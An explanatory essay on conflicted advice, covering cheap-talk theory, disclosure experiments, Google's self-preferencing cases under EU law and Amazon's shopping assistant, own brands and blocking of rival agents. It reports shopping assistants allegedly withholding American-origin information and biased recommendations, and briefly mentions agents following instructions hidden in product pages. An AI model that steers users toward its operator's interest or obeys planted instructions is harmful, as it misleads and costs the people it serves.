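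Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this loss mathematically in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Their model describes what economists call cheap talk, in which the sender can send any message without penalty and the listener can't check it. An adviser sees the true state, a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For a share, 0 might mean worthless and 1 excellent. She sends a message to an investor, who then chooses an action, also a number, such as how much to buy. His loss is the square of the difference between his action and the true state. Her loss is calculated the same way, except that her bias, *b*, is first added to the true state. Both of them know *b*. Researchers have since had language models play this game.

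Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the adviser reports exact numbers. If the investor believed her, she would report 0.45 when she saw 0.40. He can work this out, so he would subtract 0.05 from whatever she reported. She would then report 0.50 to offset this, so no exact report is credible.

She can still make broad claims that are true. With *b* at 0.05, she can tell him whether the state is low (0 to 0.133), middling (0.133 to 0.467) or high (0.467 to 1). His best response is the midpoint of the interval she names, so he chooses 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. If the state is 0.467, she would like him to choose 0.517, which is halfway between 0.3 and 0.733. She therefore prefers 0.3 when the state is just below 0.467 and 0.733 when it is just above, so she gains nothing by naming the wrong interval. The high interval covers more than half of the range, much as Salomon gave most of the shares it rated a Buy.

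For this to work, each interval has to be 4*b* longer than the one below it. Even if the lowest has almost no length, *N* intervals together take up 4*b* × (0 + 1 + ... + (*N* − 1)), which equals 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. The whole range has length 1, so a message can distinguish *N* intervals only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. When *b* is 0.05, three intervals need 0.6 and four would need 1.2, so the adviser can distinguish at most three. When *b* is 0.25, two intervals would need exactly 1, which leaves no room for the lower one. In that case none of the adviser's information reaches the investor, even though she knows the exact state.

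The investor's average loss without any advice is about 0.083. Advice that tells him which of three intervals the state falls in cuts the loss to 0.016, but advice from an adviser with a bias of 0.25 does not reduce it at all. The adviser also does worse than if she could commit to reporting the exact state, because vague advice adds errors that benefit neither of them. A bank that wants investors to use its research therefore has its own reason to accept limits on its bias.

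Data on brokers fit the model fairly well. The University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* describes a study of 438,000 recommendations. Buy recommendations from the brokers who issued the smallest proportion of them outperformed those from the most optimistic brokers by half a percentage point a month. Downgrades from the most optimistic brokers were more useful than those from the brokers who seldom recommended buying.

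The model assumes that the investor knows the size of the bias and allows for it. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) found that the market as a whole did this, even during the bubble. But some investors can lose money even when the market on average allows for the bias. GAO cites another study that found the biased recommendations had moved wealth from individuals to institutions.

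### Disclosing the conflict

If individuals lose money because they don't know about a bias, the obvious remedy is to tell them. The settlement required every research report to warn on its first page that the firm might have a conflict of interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this kind of remedy in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

In an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, some students estimated the value of the coins in six jars and others advised them. Estimators saw each jar briefly from about a metre away and earned more for accurate estimates. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. In one group, advisers also earned more if the estimator was accurate, and they suggested $16.48 on average. In a second group, advisers earned more if the estimate was high, which the estimators did not know, and the average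 suggestion was $20.16. In a third group, advisers had the same incentive but the estimators were told about it, and the average suggestion was $24.16.

Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough. Disclosure raised their average estimate from about $17 to about $18, and left them with less money and the advisers with more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the expected discount, and perhaps felt freer to do so once the estimator had been warned.

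In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after she disclosed a conflict but were more likely to follow her advice, because refusing would imply that they thought she was corrupt. This pressure to comply weakened when someone else made the disclosure, when people decided in private or when they could change their minds later. A shopper who consults an AI assistant at home decides in private, so she may feel less of this pressure.

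Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflicting incentive. Advisers who would have to disclose it often turned it down, and the advice improved. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure also reduced bias when the person receiving the advice could penalise the adviser. The coin-jar advisers could not refuse the conflict and faced no such penalty. A shop's AI assistant can't decline the shop's commission either, so to be useful, disclosure would have to put pressure on the operator.

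### A proposed rule for predictive software

In July 2023 the SEC proposed relying less on disclosure when brokers and investment advisers use software to influence customers. Its proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, covered technologies that "optimize for, predict, guide, forecast, or direct" investment-related behaviour or outcomes. A broker that earns a commission on each trade, for example, gains if its app encourages customers to trade more often.

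A firm would have had to check whether its use of such a technology with investors created a conflict of interest. If the conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate it or neutralise its effect. Disclosing the conflict to the investor would not have been enough. The firm would also have needed written procedures and records. The SEC's main argument for the stricter duty was that one piece of software can quickly give a very large number of people the same advice favouring the firm. It also worried that firms might not understand how their own systems reached a result, and expected that requiring firms to test them would improve that understanding.

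Trade associations for brokers and fund managers asked the SEC to withdraw the proposal, and two of its five commissioners voted against it. Critics thought the definition was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets. This concern was reasonable, since the SEC's own description of similar technologies included lookup tables and correlation matrices. Critics also argued that existing duties dealt with serious conflicts, that firms might abandon useful tools rather than test them all, and that the SEC lacked the authority to make firms eliminate conflicts instead of disclosing them.

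*The SEC’s data analytics rule and the “Netflix problem” in securities regulation* (Tierney, 2023) defends the move away from disclosure. Tierney argues that because the technology is opaque and investors have limited attention, competition and firms' concern for their reputations are unlikely to protect retail customers. The coin-jar experiment supports his doubts about disclosure, but it doesn't show that a rule covering so much software would have been worth the cost.

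In June 2025 the SEC, by then under new leadership, withdrew the proposal along with thirteen others. Investment advisers still owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and brokers must still act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. These duties still don't cover Tierney's main concern, which was software that influences investors without making a recommendation, such as a prompt or a game-like feature in a trading app.

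## Google Search ranking its own services

A search engine can influence what people buy by the order of its results, because people mostly click on what they see first. Google Search ranks websites, and Google also runs services for comparing products, hotels and flights that appear among the results. Google therefore makes recommendations on a page where it also competes. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, has been investigating since 2010 whether Google gives its own services better positions than their rivals.

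### The shopping box

A comparison shopping service collects offers from many online shops so that users can compare prices. Google launched one in the United States in 2002 and brought it to Europe in 2004. By then, several independent sites already offered the same kind of service, and they relied on Google Search for many of their visitors.

In 2017 the Commission found that Google had been favouring its own service since 2008. Google showed that service's offers in a box at or near the top of the results page, with pictures and prices. Rival services could appear only as ordinary links, and Google's ranking algorithms pushed those links down the list. One algorithm, Panda, demoted sites with little original content, which included almost every site that gathers other companies' offers. Google's own service also had little original content, but Google did not apply these algorithms to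 it.

According to the Commission, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average on the fourth page of results. The ten links on the first page received about 95 per cent of clicks, and the top link on the second page about 1 per cent. Clicks depended partly on position and not only on relevance, since moving the same link from first to third place cut its clicks by about half.

The Commission fined Google €2,424,495,000. It calculated the fine from the service's revenue in 13 European countries, according to a Commission fact sheet reposted by the document site Relayto. Google could keep the service but had 90 days to start positioning and displaying rival services using the same processes and methods as for its own.

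Google responded by auctioning the places in the box. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* (2026), a trade-press account of a later Commission decision, describes how the auctions work. A shop cannot bid directly, so it gives its list of goods to a comparison service, which chooses the offers to bid on and pays Google for each click. Google Shopping bids in the same auctions, so when it wins, one part of Google pays another. Nearly all the ads link to the shop, so a rival comparison service can win a place in the box without gaining a visitor to its own site. A Stockholm court has since awarded Klarna Technologies damages over comparison shopping and, according to PPC Land, found that the abuse never stopped.

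### What the EU courts required

The 2017 decision applied Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. Google challenged the decision, but the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, upheld the fine in 2021. The court found no objective justification for Google's conduct and held that the Commission did not have to work out what the market would have looked like without that conduct. The judges found the favouritism somewhat abnormal for a search engine, whose value to users depends on being open to results from other sites.

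The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024 (Clifford Chance, *EU Court of Justice Judgment in the Google Shopping case*, 2025). But in the same judgment, case C-48/22 P, the court held that a dominant company that favours its own product breaks the law only if its conduct departs from "competition on the merits", which roughly means winning customers with a better or cheaper product, and is capable of restricting competition.

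The Commission had shown this from market conditions. Comparison sites needed many visitors to be useful and got a large share of them from Google. Users concentrated on the first few results. The sites also could not effectively replace the visitors they lost, since advertising and mobile apps brought in too few. In those conditions, showing one service in a box while demoting the others was discriminatory and could drive rivals out for reasons unrelated to their quality.

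The vacuum cleaner shop's assistant would almost certainly pass this test even if it always recommended the shop's own brand. The shop is not dominant, and rival brands can reach customers in many other ways. Article 102 protects competition in a market, so it does little for a single customer who gets bad advice.

### A rule that needs no proof of harm

The Google Shopping case took about fourteen years from the opening of the investigation to the final judgment. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 was meant to avoid such delays. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission has designated because many businesses depend on their services to reach customers. Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper from ranking its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. The gatekeeper must also apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking.

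The Commission asks three questions, according to PPC Land. The first is whether Google offers something distinct from its search engine. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. A box on the results page goes beyond this if people can use it to filter and compare offers with a view to buying, or to do something unrelated to searching, such as translating a phrase. A box can also count as distinct if its contents don't come from searching the web. The Commission takes this view of Google's sports results, which consist mainly of data licensed from a few suppliers.

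Next, the Commission checks whether other companies offer similar services that also appear in Google's results. Google argued that a service is similar only if users see it as an alternative, which is close to how competition lawyers define a market. The Commission rejected this test and compared what the services do.

The Commission then considers whether Google treats its own service better. Position on the page is only one part of that treatment, because pictures, interactive features and the amount of information shown can also draw attention. Google may not, without good reason, require rivals to become its business partners to get equal prominence. The Commission reasons that a rival that did so would become a supplier to Google's own service.

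None of these questions concerns harm to competitors or users. Google objected that the Commission had no evidence of harm, and the Commission answered that it did not need any. Not having to prove harm makes the rule much easier to enforce than Article 102, but the rule can also cover conduct that hardly matters. For example, when a user searches for "play solitaire", Google shows a game that it wrote. The Commission counted this as a breach because other game sites do not get the same interactive box.

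### The decision of July 2026

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search and €430 million for restricting how app developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside Google's app store. The Commission announced both decisions in *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Its search decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers Google's services for products, flights, trains, lodging and local places, including Google Maps, as well as its translation, sports and games features.

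Google had 60 days to end the breach and explain how it would do so. It could give similar services the same prominence as its own, remove the extra prominence from its own, or choose something in between. The fine was about 0.13 per cent of annual turnover, partly because this was one of the first decisions under the Act. The Commission can impose further penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day Google is late in complying. Based on 2025 turnover of about €357 billion, that is up to roughly €49 million a day, so ten days of delay could cost more than the original fine.

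Google changed its European results pages on 8 September. *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* (Reuters, in Foo) describes a layout with one specialised search service displayed prominently at the top, followed by two more with fewer details. A row of hotels, airlines or restaurants comes below them, without features such as live prices. Search marketers quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2026) found Expedia and other travel sites listed alongside Google in the new hotel results. Google's algorithm still sets the order, so Google remains the recommender.

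Google has said it intends to appeal the self-preferencing decision, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* that the appeals Google announced in late September concern other orders under the Act, on sharing search data with competitors and opening up its Android phone software.

### Whether users lose from equal treatment

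Google's defence is that people like getting prices, maps and ratings directly on the results page. In *An update on our compliance with the DMA*, Google complained that a few sites wanted to ban anything more sophisticated than a plain blue link. It then experimented with removing some hotel features from its results in Germany, Belgium and Estonia. Google reported that users were less satisfied, took longer to find hotels and gave up more often. Hotels lost more than 10 per cent of their traffic from Google, while traffic to booking and comparison sites stayed about the same.

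The experiment is reasonable evidence that people found the features useful, but it does not show that they preferred Google's version to a rival's, because it removed features without giving rival services an equivalent place. PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, argued after the July decision that compliance meant removing features. But the decision also allowed Google to give others the same prominence.

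Google called the September changes the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's history. It said that tests with millions of European users had shown high dissatisfaction, and that earlier changes under the Act had cut free traffic for direct bookings by 30 per cent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, points out that every figure behind these claims comes from Google. Search Engine Roundtable adds that Google is inconsistent about what counts as quality. Google's AI-written answers also send less traffic to websites and lead people to search more, but Google does not describe those answers as a decline in quality.

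In an older experiment, which Michael Luca, Tim Wu and colleagues published in 2015, some participants saw Google's box for local businesses, filled only with its own content, and others saw a box filled from across the web by ordinary ranking. The second group was about 40 per cent more likely to engage with the box. This study also had an interested sponsor, Yelp, a review site that competes with Google. Still, the design isolates the effect of the box's contents, because both groups saw a box and only its contents differed.

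Consumer and business groups are divided on the remedy. BEUC, Europe's main consumer organisation, supports it in *European Commission is right to prevent Google’s anti-steering and self-preferencing practices* (2026). Rail, airline and hospitality groups also welcomed it, but CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) warns that the decision leaves open how compliance will work in practice. Hotels have particular reason for concern because they pay commission on bookings made through sites such as Booking.com, and the new layout puts those sites above them.

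### Independent advice as a benchmark

Equal treatment of companies does not guarantee good recommendations for users. Jens-Uwe Franck, a legal scholar, and Martin Peitz, an economist, have written about "recommendation power", a platform's power to steer its users' choices through its recommendations. They compare those choices with the ones users would make if their adviser had no stake in the result.

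In an invented example, 100 people search for a hotel in Lisbon. With independent advice, 50 would book on a hotel's own website, 40 through a booking site and 10 through Google's hotel service. If Google's results page leads 45 people to use its own service, that is 35 more than with independent advice. Suppose Google then gives the top places to booking sites, and 80 people book through those. Google no longer favours itself, but twice as many people use booking sites as would with independent advice. The booking sites also rank hotels and earn commission from them.

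An independent adviser would put Google's hotel service first if it were the best choice for most people. Under Article 6(5), the Commission instead compares how Google treats similar services, and does not have to decide which one is best for a particular traveller.

Equal treatment is easier to check, because an outsider can compare the boxes on a results page. Nobody can directly observe what 100 people would have done with independent advice, but a researcher could approximate it by hiding the names of the services and asking people to choose, or by asking experts who earn nothing from the bookings. The independent-advice benchmark is more relevant to an AI adviser, which is supposed to serve the user. An assistant that gave every paying hotel an equal chance of a recommendation would treat the hotels fairly but still give the traveller poor advice.

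### AI-written answers

The July decision does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above many search results, or AI Mode, which answers searches conversationally. The Commission says only that Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both products, and that talks will continue. In *Leading European Publishers Welcome European Commission's DMA decision Against Google for Self-Preferencing* (2026), the European Publishers Council welcomes the application of the non-discrimination principle to AI answers, but the Commission's announcement contains no ruling on them. According to PhocusWire, a separate Commission inquiry concerns the unpaid use of publishers' content in AI summaries.

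The three questions in the July decision give some idea of how the rule might apply. The Commission accepted Google's argument that search results can take any form, including direct answers, so a short summary of several web pages might count as part of the search engine. An answer that lets a traveller filter hotels by price and start a booking looks much more like the hotel service that the Commission treated as distinct. An answer that relies mostly on licensed data or on shops' product lists could face the same objection as the sports results.

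According to PPC Land, the decision could be a template for a later one on AI. But it also reports that a Frankfurt court, ruling in a surgeon's lawsuit over an AI Overview, took a narrow view of what counts as a separate product. The court acknowledged that whether such summaries are part of a search engine remains unsettled.

Even if the rule applies, favouritism will be harder to detect in a written answer. On a results page, a regulator can see that one hotel service has a large box with a map and another has a plain link. An AI answer might mention three services in equally long sentences and describe Google's as the most convenient. The answer might differ each time someone asks, so a regulator would need to run repeated tests that vary which company owns which service, similar to the tests an operator can run on refund decisions. Advertising in chatbots raises the same problem even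 when the operator owns none of the services it recommends.

### When authorities ask for a sale

In both search cases, the Commission let Google keep its services and regulated how it displayed them. It has been stricter about advertising technology. When someone opens a news site, software sells the advertising space on the page in a fraction of a second. Google's publisher ad server, DFP, manages the space for the site. Google's exchange, AdX, auctions that space, and other Google tools bid for advertisers. Google therefore acts for the seller and many of the buyers, and also runs the auction between them.

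A US court found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two advertising technology markets. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) describes policies that favoured Google, including "Last Look", which let Google's ad exchange, AdX, see the best competing offer before completing its own auction. If a rival exchange offered $2.00 for an advertising space, a buyer on AdX could win it for a cent more, even if that buyer had been willing to pay $3.00. A sealed auction might have earned the website more.

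The US Department of Justice and 17 states asked the court to make Google sell AdX, publish the code that decides the final auction, and sell the rest of DFP if the other remedies failed. Judge Leonie Brinkema rejected all three requests on 2 September 2026, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). She adopted most of the conduct rules the two sides had proposed, which change how the auctions work but leave Google as the owner. At closing arguments the previous November, she had worried that a sale would take much longer than conduct rules, especially during an appeal. Her order set a 30-day deadline for a final judgment. Montoya thinks the ruling, together with the remedies in the separate US search case, changes very little for Google's monopolies.

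The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over much the same conduct. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts the American ruling with the Commission's preliminary view that only selling part of Google's advertising business would solve the problem. The Commission had first asked Google to propose its own remedy.

Under EU competition law, the Commission may order a sale only if no conduct rule would be equally effective, or if an equally effective rule would burden the company more. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can consider a sale after finding systematic non-compliance, which normally requires at least three decisions against the company within eight years. The two decisions of July 2026 were the first against Google under the Act.

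A sale makes more sense for Google's ad exchange, AdX, than for the shopping box. AdX has its own customers and revenue, so another company could run it. The shopping box is only part of a results page, and a buyer would still depend on Google to display it. Conduct rules are also harder to check in an auction, because the decisive steps happen in milliseconds inside Google's software. An AI model's choice of words is about as hard to inspect from outside, which strengthens the case for separation. But selling the model to another company would not remove a bias the model had already learned, and the new owner might have its own products to promote.

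## Amazon as shop assistant, seller and judge of complaints

Amazon runs a shop where outside sellers offer goods alongside Amazon's own, whereas Google's results page sends people to other shops. Amazon answers shoppers' questions, orders the search results, sells some of the best places on the page and rules on complaints against the outside sellers. It can play all four roles in the sale of a single vacuum cleaner.

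### One purchase

A US shopper who types a question into Amazon's search bar may get an answer from Alexa for Shopping, an AI assistant that Amazon introduced in May 2026. It replaced Rufus, which helped over 300 million customers in 2025. The assistant compares products, writes buying guides and adds items to the cart. It also puts overviews at the top of search results and on product pages. Further down a product page, a paragraph headed "Customers say" sums up the reviews, and Amazon states that AI generates it. Since 2023 Amazon has offered sellers an AI tool that drafts their product titles and descriptions.

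Brands pay for some of what the shopper sees. According to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026), ads can appear inside conversations with the assistant, and existing ad campaigns are automatically eligible. Brands can also sponsor prompts, which appear in search results or on product pages and open a conversation with the assistant about a product. Amazon Ads calls these prompts "a virtual product expert" and reports that adding them to one type of ad raised conversions by 6 per cent. Even if a prompt is labelled as an ad, the shopper may not know whether the sponsorship affects the answers that follow.

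The assistant also does some customer service. In 2025 Amazon said that Rufus could explain refunds, guide customers through replacing damaged goods and help with returns. It did not say that Rufus could decide disputed claims. Amazon also reported that customers who used Rufus while shopping were over 60 per cent more likely to buy something, which is a seller's measure of success. The figure is weak evidence of the assistant's effect, because people who already intend to buy probably ask more questions.

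These features run on several models. In 2025 Amazon described software that sent each question to one of a group of models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's Nova and a custom model. MediaPost's *Amazon Shifts Strategy, Replaces Rufus With Alexa Shopping Agent* reports that the Rufus technology still powers parts of the new assistant. Amazon chose this mix for speed, ability and quality. The mix does not separate advising from selling, because all the models have the same operator. Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* also describes a single assistant whose memory extends across the shop and Alexa devices.

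### Claims against outside sellers

Under the A-to-z Guarantee, a buyer can ask Amazon for a refund if an order from an outside seller never arrives or is faulty. Amazon's US rules normally require the buyer to contact the seller first and allow 48 hours for a response. If that fails, the buyer can file a claim, which Amazon investigates. A seller who doesn't answer Amazon's request for information within 72 hours may lose the claim. When Amazon grants a claim, it usually takes the refund from the seller's account. The claim can also count towards the seller's order defect rate, which Amazon expects sellers to keep below 1 per cent.

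Amazon grants some claims automatically under rules that need no language model, for example when the seller missed the shipping date. Amazon's *Your A-to-z Claims questions answered*, an undated reply to sellers, describes trained specialists who review each of the other claims. By this account, people still decide the contested cases, and machine learning and human investigators help to detect abusive claims.

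Amazon is a less obviously biased judge than the vacuum cleaner shop, because another seller usually pays the refund. But ruling in the buyer's favour keeps the buyer loyal to Amazon at the seller's expense, much as the village of Monroeville gained from fines that motorists paid. The seller may also compete with Amazon's own retail business.

Amazon has a further interest in delivery disputes because it sells shipping labels that protect sellers from its own rulings. If a seller buys the label through Amazon and ships on time, Amazon pays for any delivery claim and does not count it against the seller. When a seller asked why other labels did not get the same treatment, Amazon answered that taking on this risk was a feature of its service.

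Sellers who replied to Amazon's answers complained that buyers often file claims without contacting them first. One described a buyer who filed four times in four months and won on the fourth attempt. These complaints come from people who lost, and they don't show how often Amazon errs. Amazon conceded that its specialists sometimes get decisions wrong and pointed sellers to the appeal process. Amazon's *Appeal an A-to-z Guarantee claim* gives sellers 30 days to submit new evidence. The appeal goes back to Amazon, which does not promise a different reviewer. *Withrow* would require one at a government agency whose decisions the law subjects to review.

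Amazon says that external insurance specialists help it analyse claims that a defective product caused injury or damaged property. It pays claims under $1,000 itself, and these make up more than 80 per cent of cases. Amazon could also use outside reviewers for ordinary appeals, though their fees might exceed the price of many disputed goods.

### Amazon's own brands in search

Amazon sells products under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, and ranks them alongside other brands in its search results. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) examines 3,019 searches by 184 frequent Amazon shoppers, recorded with a browser extension. Within the same search, Amazon's brands appeared about six places higher than other products. Their low prices and good ratings explained part of the gap. After the researchers adjusted for price, ratings, delivery speed and how well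 a product matched the search words, Amazon's brands still appeared nearly four places higher. Paying for a sponsored listing moved a product up about six and a half places.

Across several versions of this test, an Amazon brand name helped a product 30 to 60 per cent as much as sponsorship did. The researchers could not see how often people clicked on or bought each product, so some of this advantage may have been deserved.

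Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites and collected over eight million listings. Amazon's brands ranked 24 places higher than their price, ratings and a few other features predicted, one of the largest advantages in his comparison with 142 other brands. His estimate may be larger than Farronato's because he allowed for fewer features and used popular search terms that return long lists. The result also depends on the measure used, since tests of how visible offers are across a whole marketplace, rather than in single searches, have found almost no self-preferencing on three of Amazon's sites.

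Waldfogel's data are more informative about change over time. In September 2023 the European Commission designated Amazon a gatekeeper, which made it subject to the same ban on self-preferencing as Google. About two months later the advantage of Amazon's brands fell from 30 places to 20, while the rankings of other major brands didn't change. Any given Amazon product dropped only about two places, so most of the fall came from a change in which of its own products Amazon showed. The rankings also changed outside the EU, and the FTC had sued Amazon in the same month as the designation, so it is hard to know which authority Amazon was responding to, if either.

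Amazon denies favouring its own brands. In a March 2024 compliance report, it stated that its ranking models do not take into account whether a product is its own. Such a model could still favour Amazon's brands indirectly, by rewarding something they tend to have, such as many reviews.

The FTC alleges that Amazon biases search results to favour its own products over ones it knows are better. This allegation is a small part of the agency's monopoly case, which mainly concerns how Amazon treats sellers who charge less elsewhere or want to ship their own goods. The judge moved the trial from October 2026 to February 2027.

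The EU had obtained some changes without a trial. In December 2022 the European Commission closed two competition cases after Amazon made binding commitments, some lasting five years and others seven. Amazon agreed to an information barrier that stops its own retail business from using outside sellers' non-public data, such as their sales figures. It also promised to treat sellers equally when choosing whose offer of a product gets the main purchase button, known as the Buy Box. If a second offer differs enough in price or delivery, Amazon must display that too. An independent trustee monitors compliance.

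An AI assistant makes such a barrier harder to define. Sales figures show that a shopper rejected a seller's vacuum cleaner, but she may tell the assistant that it was too heavy, which would be useful to anyone designing a rival product. The barrier would have to cover what shoppers say about outside sellers' goods as well as what they buy.

### American-made goods and the assistants

In September 2026, US senators Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, and Rick Scott, a Republican, asked the FTC to investigate Amazon's and Walmart's shopping assistants. *Amazon, Walmart shopping chatbots accused of suppressing ‘Made in USA’ products* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the senators relied on a study by a think tank led by Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it sued Amazon. The study found that the assistants could suppress information about American origin while giving the origin of goods from other countries,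 including China. It also found that the assistants could identify doubtful "Made in USA" claims, but that the retailers did not use this ability to police their listings.

The letter cites a reply from Amazon's assistant, which was asked why the shop has no filter for American-made goods. The assistant said a filter would "redirect significant sales away from their largest seller base", meaning overseas manufacturers. Walmart's assistant, Sparky, described the failure to flag suspicious claims as "a business calculation, not a legal justification".

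These answers are weak evidence of what either company intended. A language model can produce a plausible reason for a company's decision without information about how the company made it. The difference in treatment between American and foreign goods is better evidence, because other researchers can repeat the questions and count the answers.

Amazon called the suggestion that it intentionally withholds this information "fundamentally wrong". It said it currently sends customers who ask about origin to the product pages to ensure accuracy. That policy would not explain why an assistant answered such questions for Chinese goods but not for American ones. Sunil reports no reply from Walmart. If the study is right, the case also shows that a shop's financial interest can extend beyond its own brands, since Amazon also earns fees from the overseas sellers.

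### Keeping other companies' agents out

A shopper who distrusts Amazon's assistant might prefer to use a different one. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet whose agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It said that the agent posed as an ordinary browser, put customers' accounts at risk and gave them a worse shopping experience, because the agent might miss the best price or delivery option. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the user and should have the same access as the user, and that Amazon wanted to keep showing people ads.

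In March 2026 a federal judge provisionally barred Perplexity's agent from customers' Amazon accounts, reasoning that Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court suspended the order later that month.

Amazon next blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant entirely, and that it cited security, privacy and transparency. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, allowed Muse. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, sees a commercial motive for blocking agents, because retailers like Amazon want to keep an audience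 to whom they can show paid ads and suggest extra purchases.

The security concern is serious, because an agent with access to an account and a saved card could spend money by mistake or follow instructions that a dishonest seller has hidden in a product page. But Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, completes purchases on other companies' websites with the customer's address and card. The wider programme, Shop Direct, includes over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants, according to *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026). In January 2026, some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their goods without asking.

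Amazon could also allow outside agents under certain conditions, such as requiring them to identify themselves and ask the user to confirm each payment. It already sets conditions for sellers' automated systems in an agent policy announced in *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*.

A total ban leaves Amazon's assistant as the only one that can act inside the shop. Shoppers can still ask another chatbot for advice and then place the order themselves. But that chatbot may not have Amazon's current prices or delivery dates, and can't check what the shopper's account would show.

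### Why an accurate assistant may not be enough

Letting in an unbiased assistant might not help every shopper. Guo and colleagues model a market with three products of high, middle and low quality. The platform hosts two and earns commission only on those. Without AI, shoppers see only those two. An assistant has access to all three and shows each shopper the two that suit her best. She still makes the final choice, and she gives too much weight to whichever difference stands out, price or quality.

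An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A shopper would get $100 worth of use from the best vacuum cleaner, which costs $60, and $40 worth from a basic one, which costs $30. The best cleaner is two and a half times as good for twice the price, so its quality stands out. She buys it and is $40 better off.

The shop then adds an honest assistant. Competition lowers the best cleaner's price to $58, and the assistant also shows her a middling one, worth $80 to her and priced at $42. The best cleaner is 25 per cent better than the middling one but 38 per cent more expensive, so the price stands out. If she gives quality only 70 per cent of its proper weight, the best cleaner seems to leave her $12 better off ($70 minus $58) and the middling one seems to leave her $14 better off ($56 minus $42). She therefore buys the middling one, which actually leaves her $38 better off ($80 minus $42).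 That is $2 less than before the assistant arrived, even though the best cleaner was on her list and had become cheaper.

In the model, shoppers as a group can still gain even when some of them lose in this way. An agent that chooses for the shopper avoids the mistake but changes the prices that sellers set. For example, if the platform hosts the high- and middle-quality products, either kind of AI can raise the prices of both. The model is theoretical and assumes that the AI knows exactly what each shopper wants, so it can't predict what would happen if Amazon admitted Muse. But it shows that regulators should test what people end up buying as well as whether the recommendations are accurate.

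### Khan's argument for separation

Khan became known for *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), an article she published as a law student. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), she argued that a dominant platform should not compete with the businesses that depend on it. Such a platform can favour its own goods and use its rivals' sales data to choose which products to copy. Rivals who expect this may stop investing in new products. A rule requiring equal treatment leaves the platform's incentive in place, so a regulator has to keep monitoring a company that knows its own systems far better than the regulator does. Banning platforms from holding both roles removes the incentive, and compliance is easier to check.

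Her best-known precedent concerns railways. Around 1900, several railways in Pennsylvania also owned coal mines, so an independent mine had to send its coal on a competitor's trains. The railway could charge it a high freight rate, which did not hurt the railway's own mines because one part of the company was paying another. The railway could also give its own mines first claim on wagons when these were scarce. In the Hepburn Act of 1906, Congress prohibited railways from carrying goods that they had produced or had an interest in, except for timber and for supplies they used themselves.

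The comparison with Amazon is reasonable because the first few places in a search are scarce, as coal wagons were, and an outside seller has few other ways to reach Amazon's customers. But the railway law was harder to enforce than one might think from Khan's argument. In 1909 the US Supreme Court read it as allowing a railway to carry coal from a company whose shares the railway owned, so railways could keep their mines by putting them in separate companies. A modern law would have to state clearly that common ownership alone breaks the rule.

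Senator Elizabeth Warren has made the same case, in a line Waldfogel quotes: "You can be an umpire or you can own teams". Selling off Amazon's retail business and brands would end its competition with outside sellers, but the remaining marketplace would still both run the assistant and decide A-to-z claims.

### When a ban raises prices

Supermarkets also sell their own brands next to other companies', and economists have mostly found that this helps shoppers by adding cheaper alternatives. The same can happen on a marketplace. Suppose every dog brush costs $10 to make. Ordinary brushes sell for that price and are worth $18 to a shopper, so buying one leaves her $8 better off. An outside seller invents a brush worth $30 to her. The seller can charge almost $22 for it, since at any higher price she would do better with an ordinary brush.

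Amazon then starts selling its own brush, which is worth $24 to the shopper. Amazon could charge as little as $10 for it, which would leave her $14 better off, so the outside seller has to cut its price to about $16 to keep her. If a law banned Amazon from selling brushes, the outside seller's price would go back up to almost $22.

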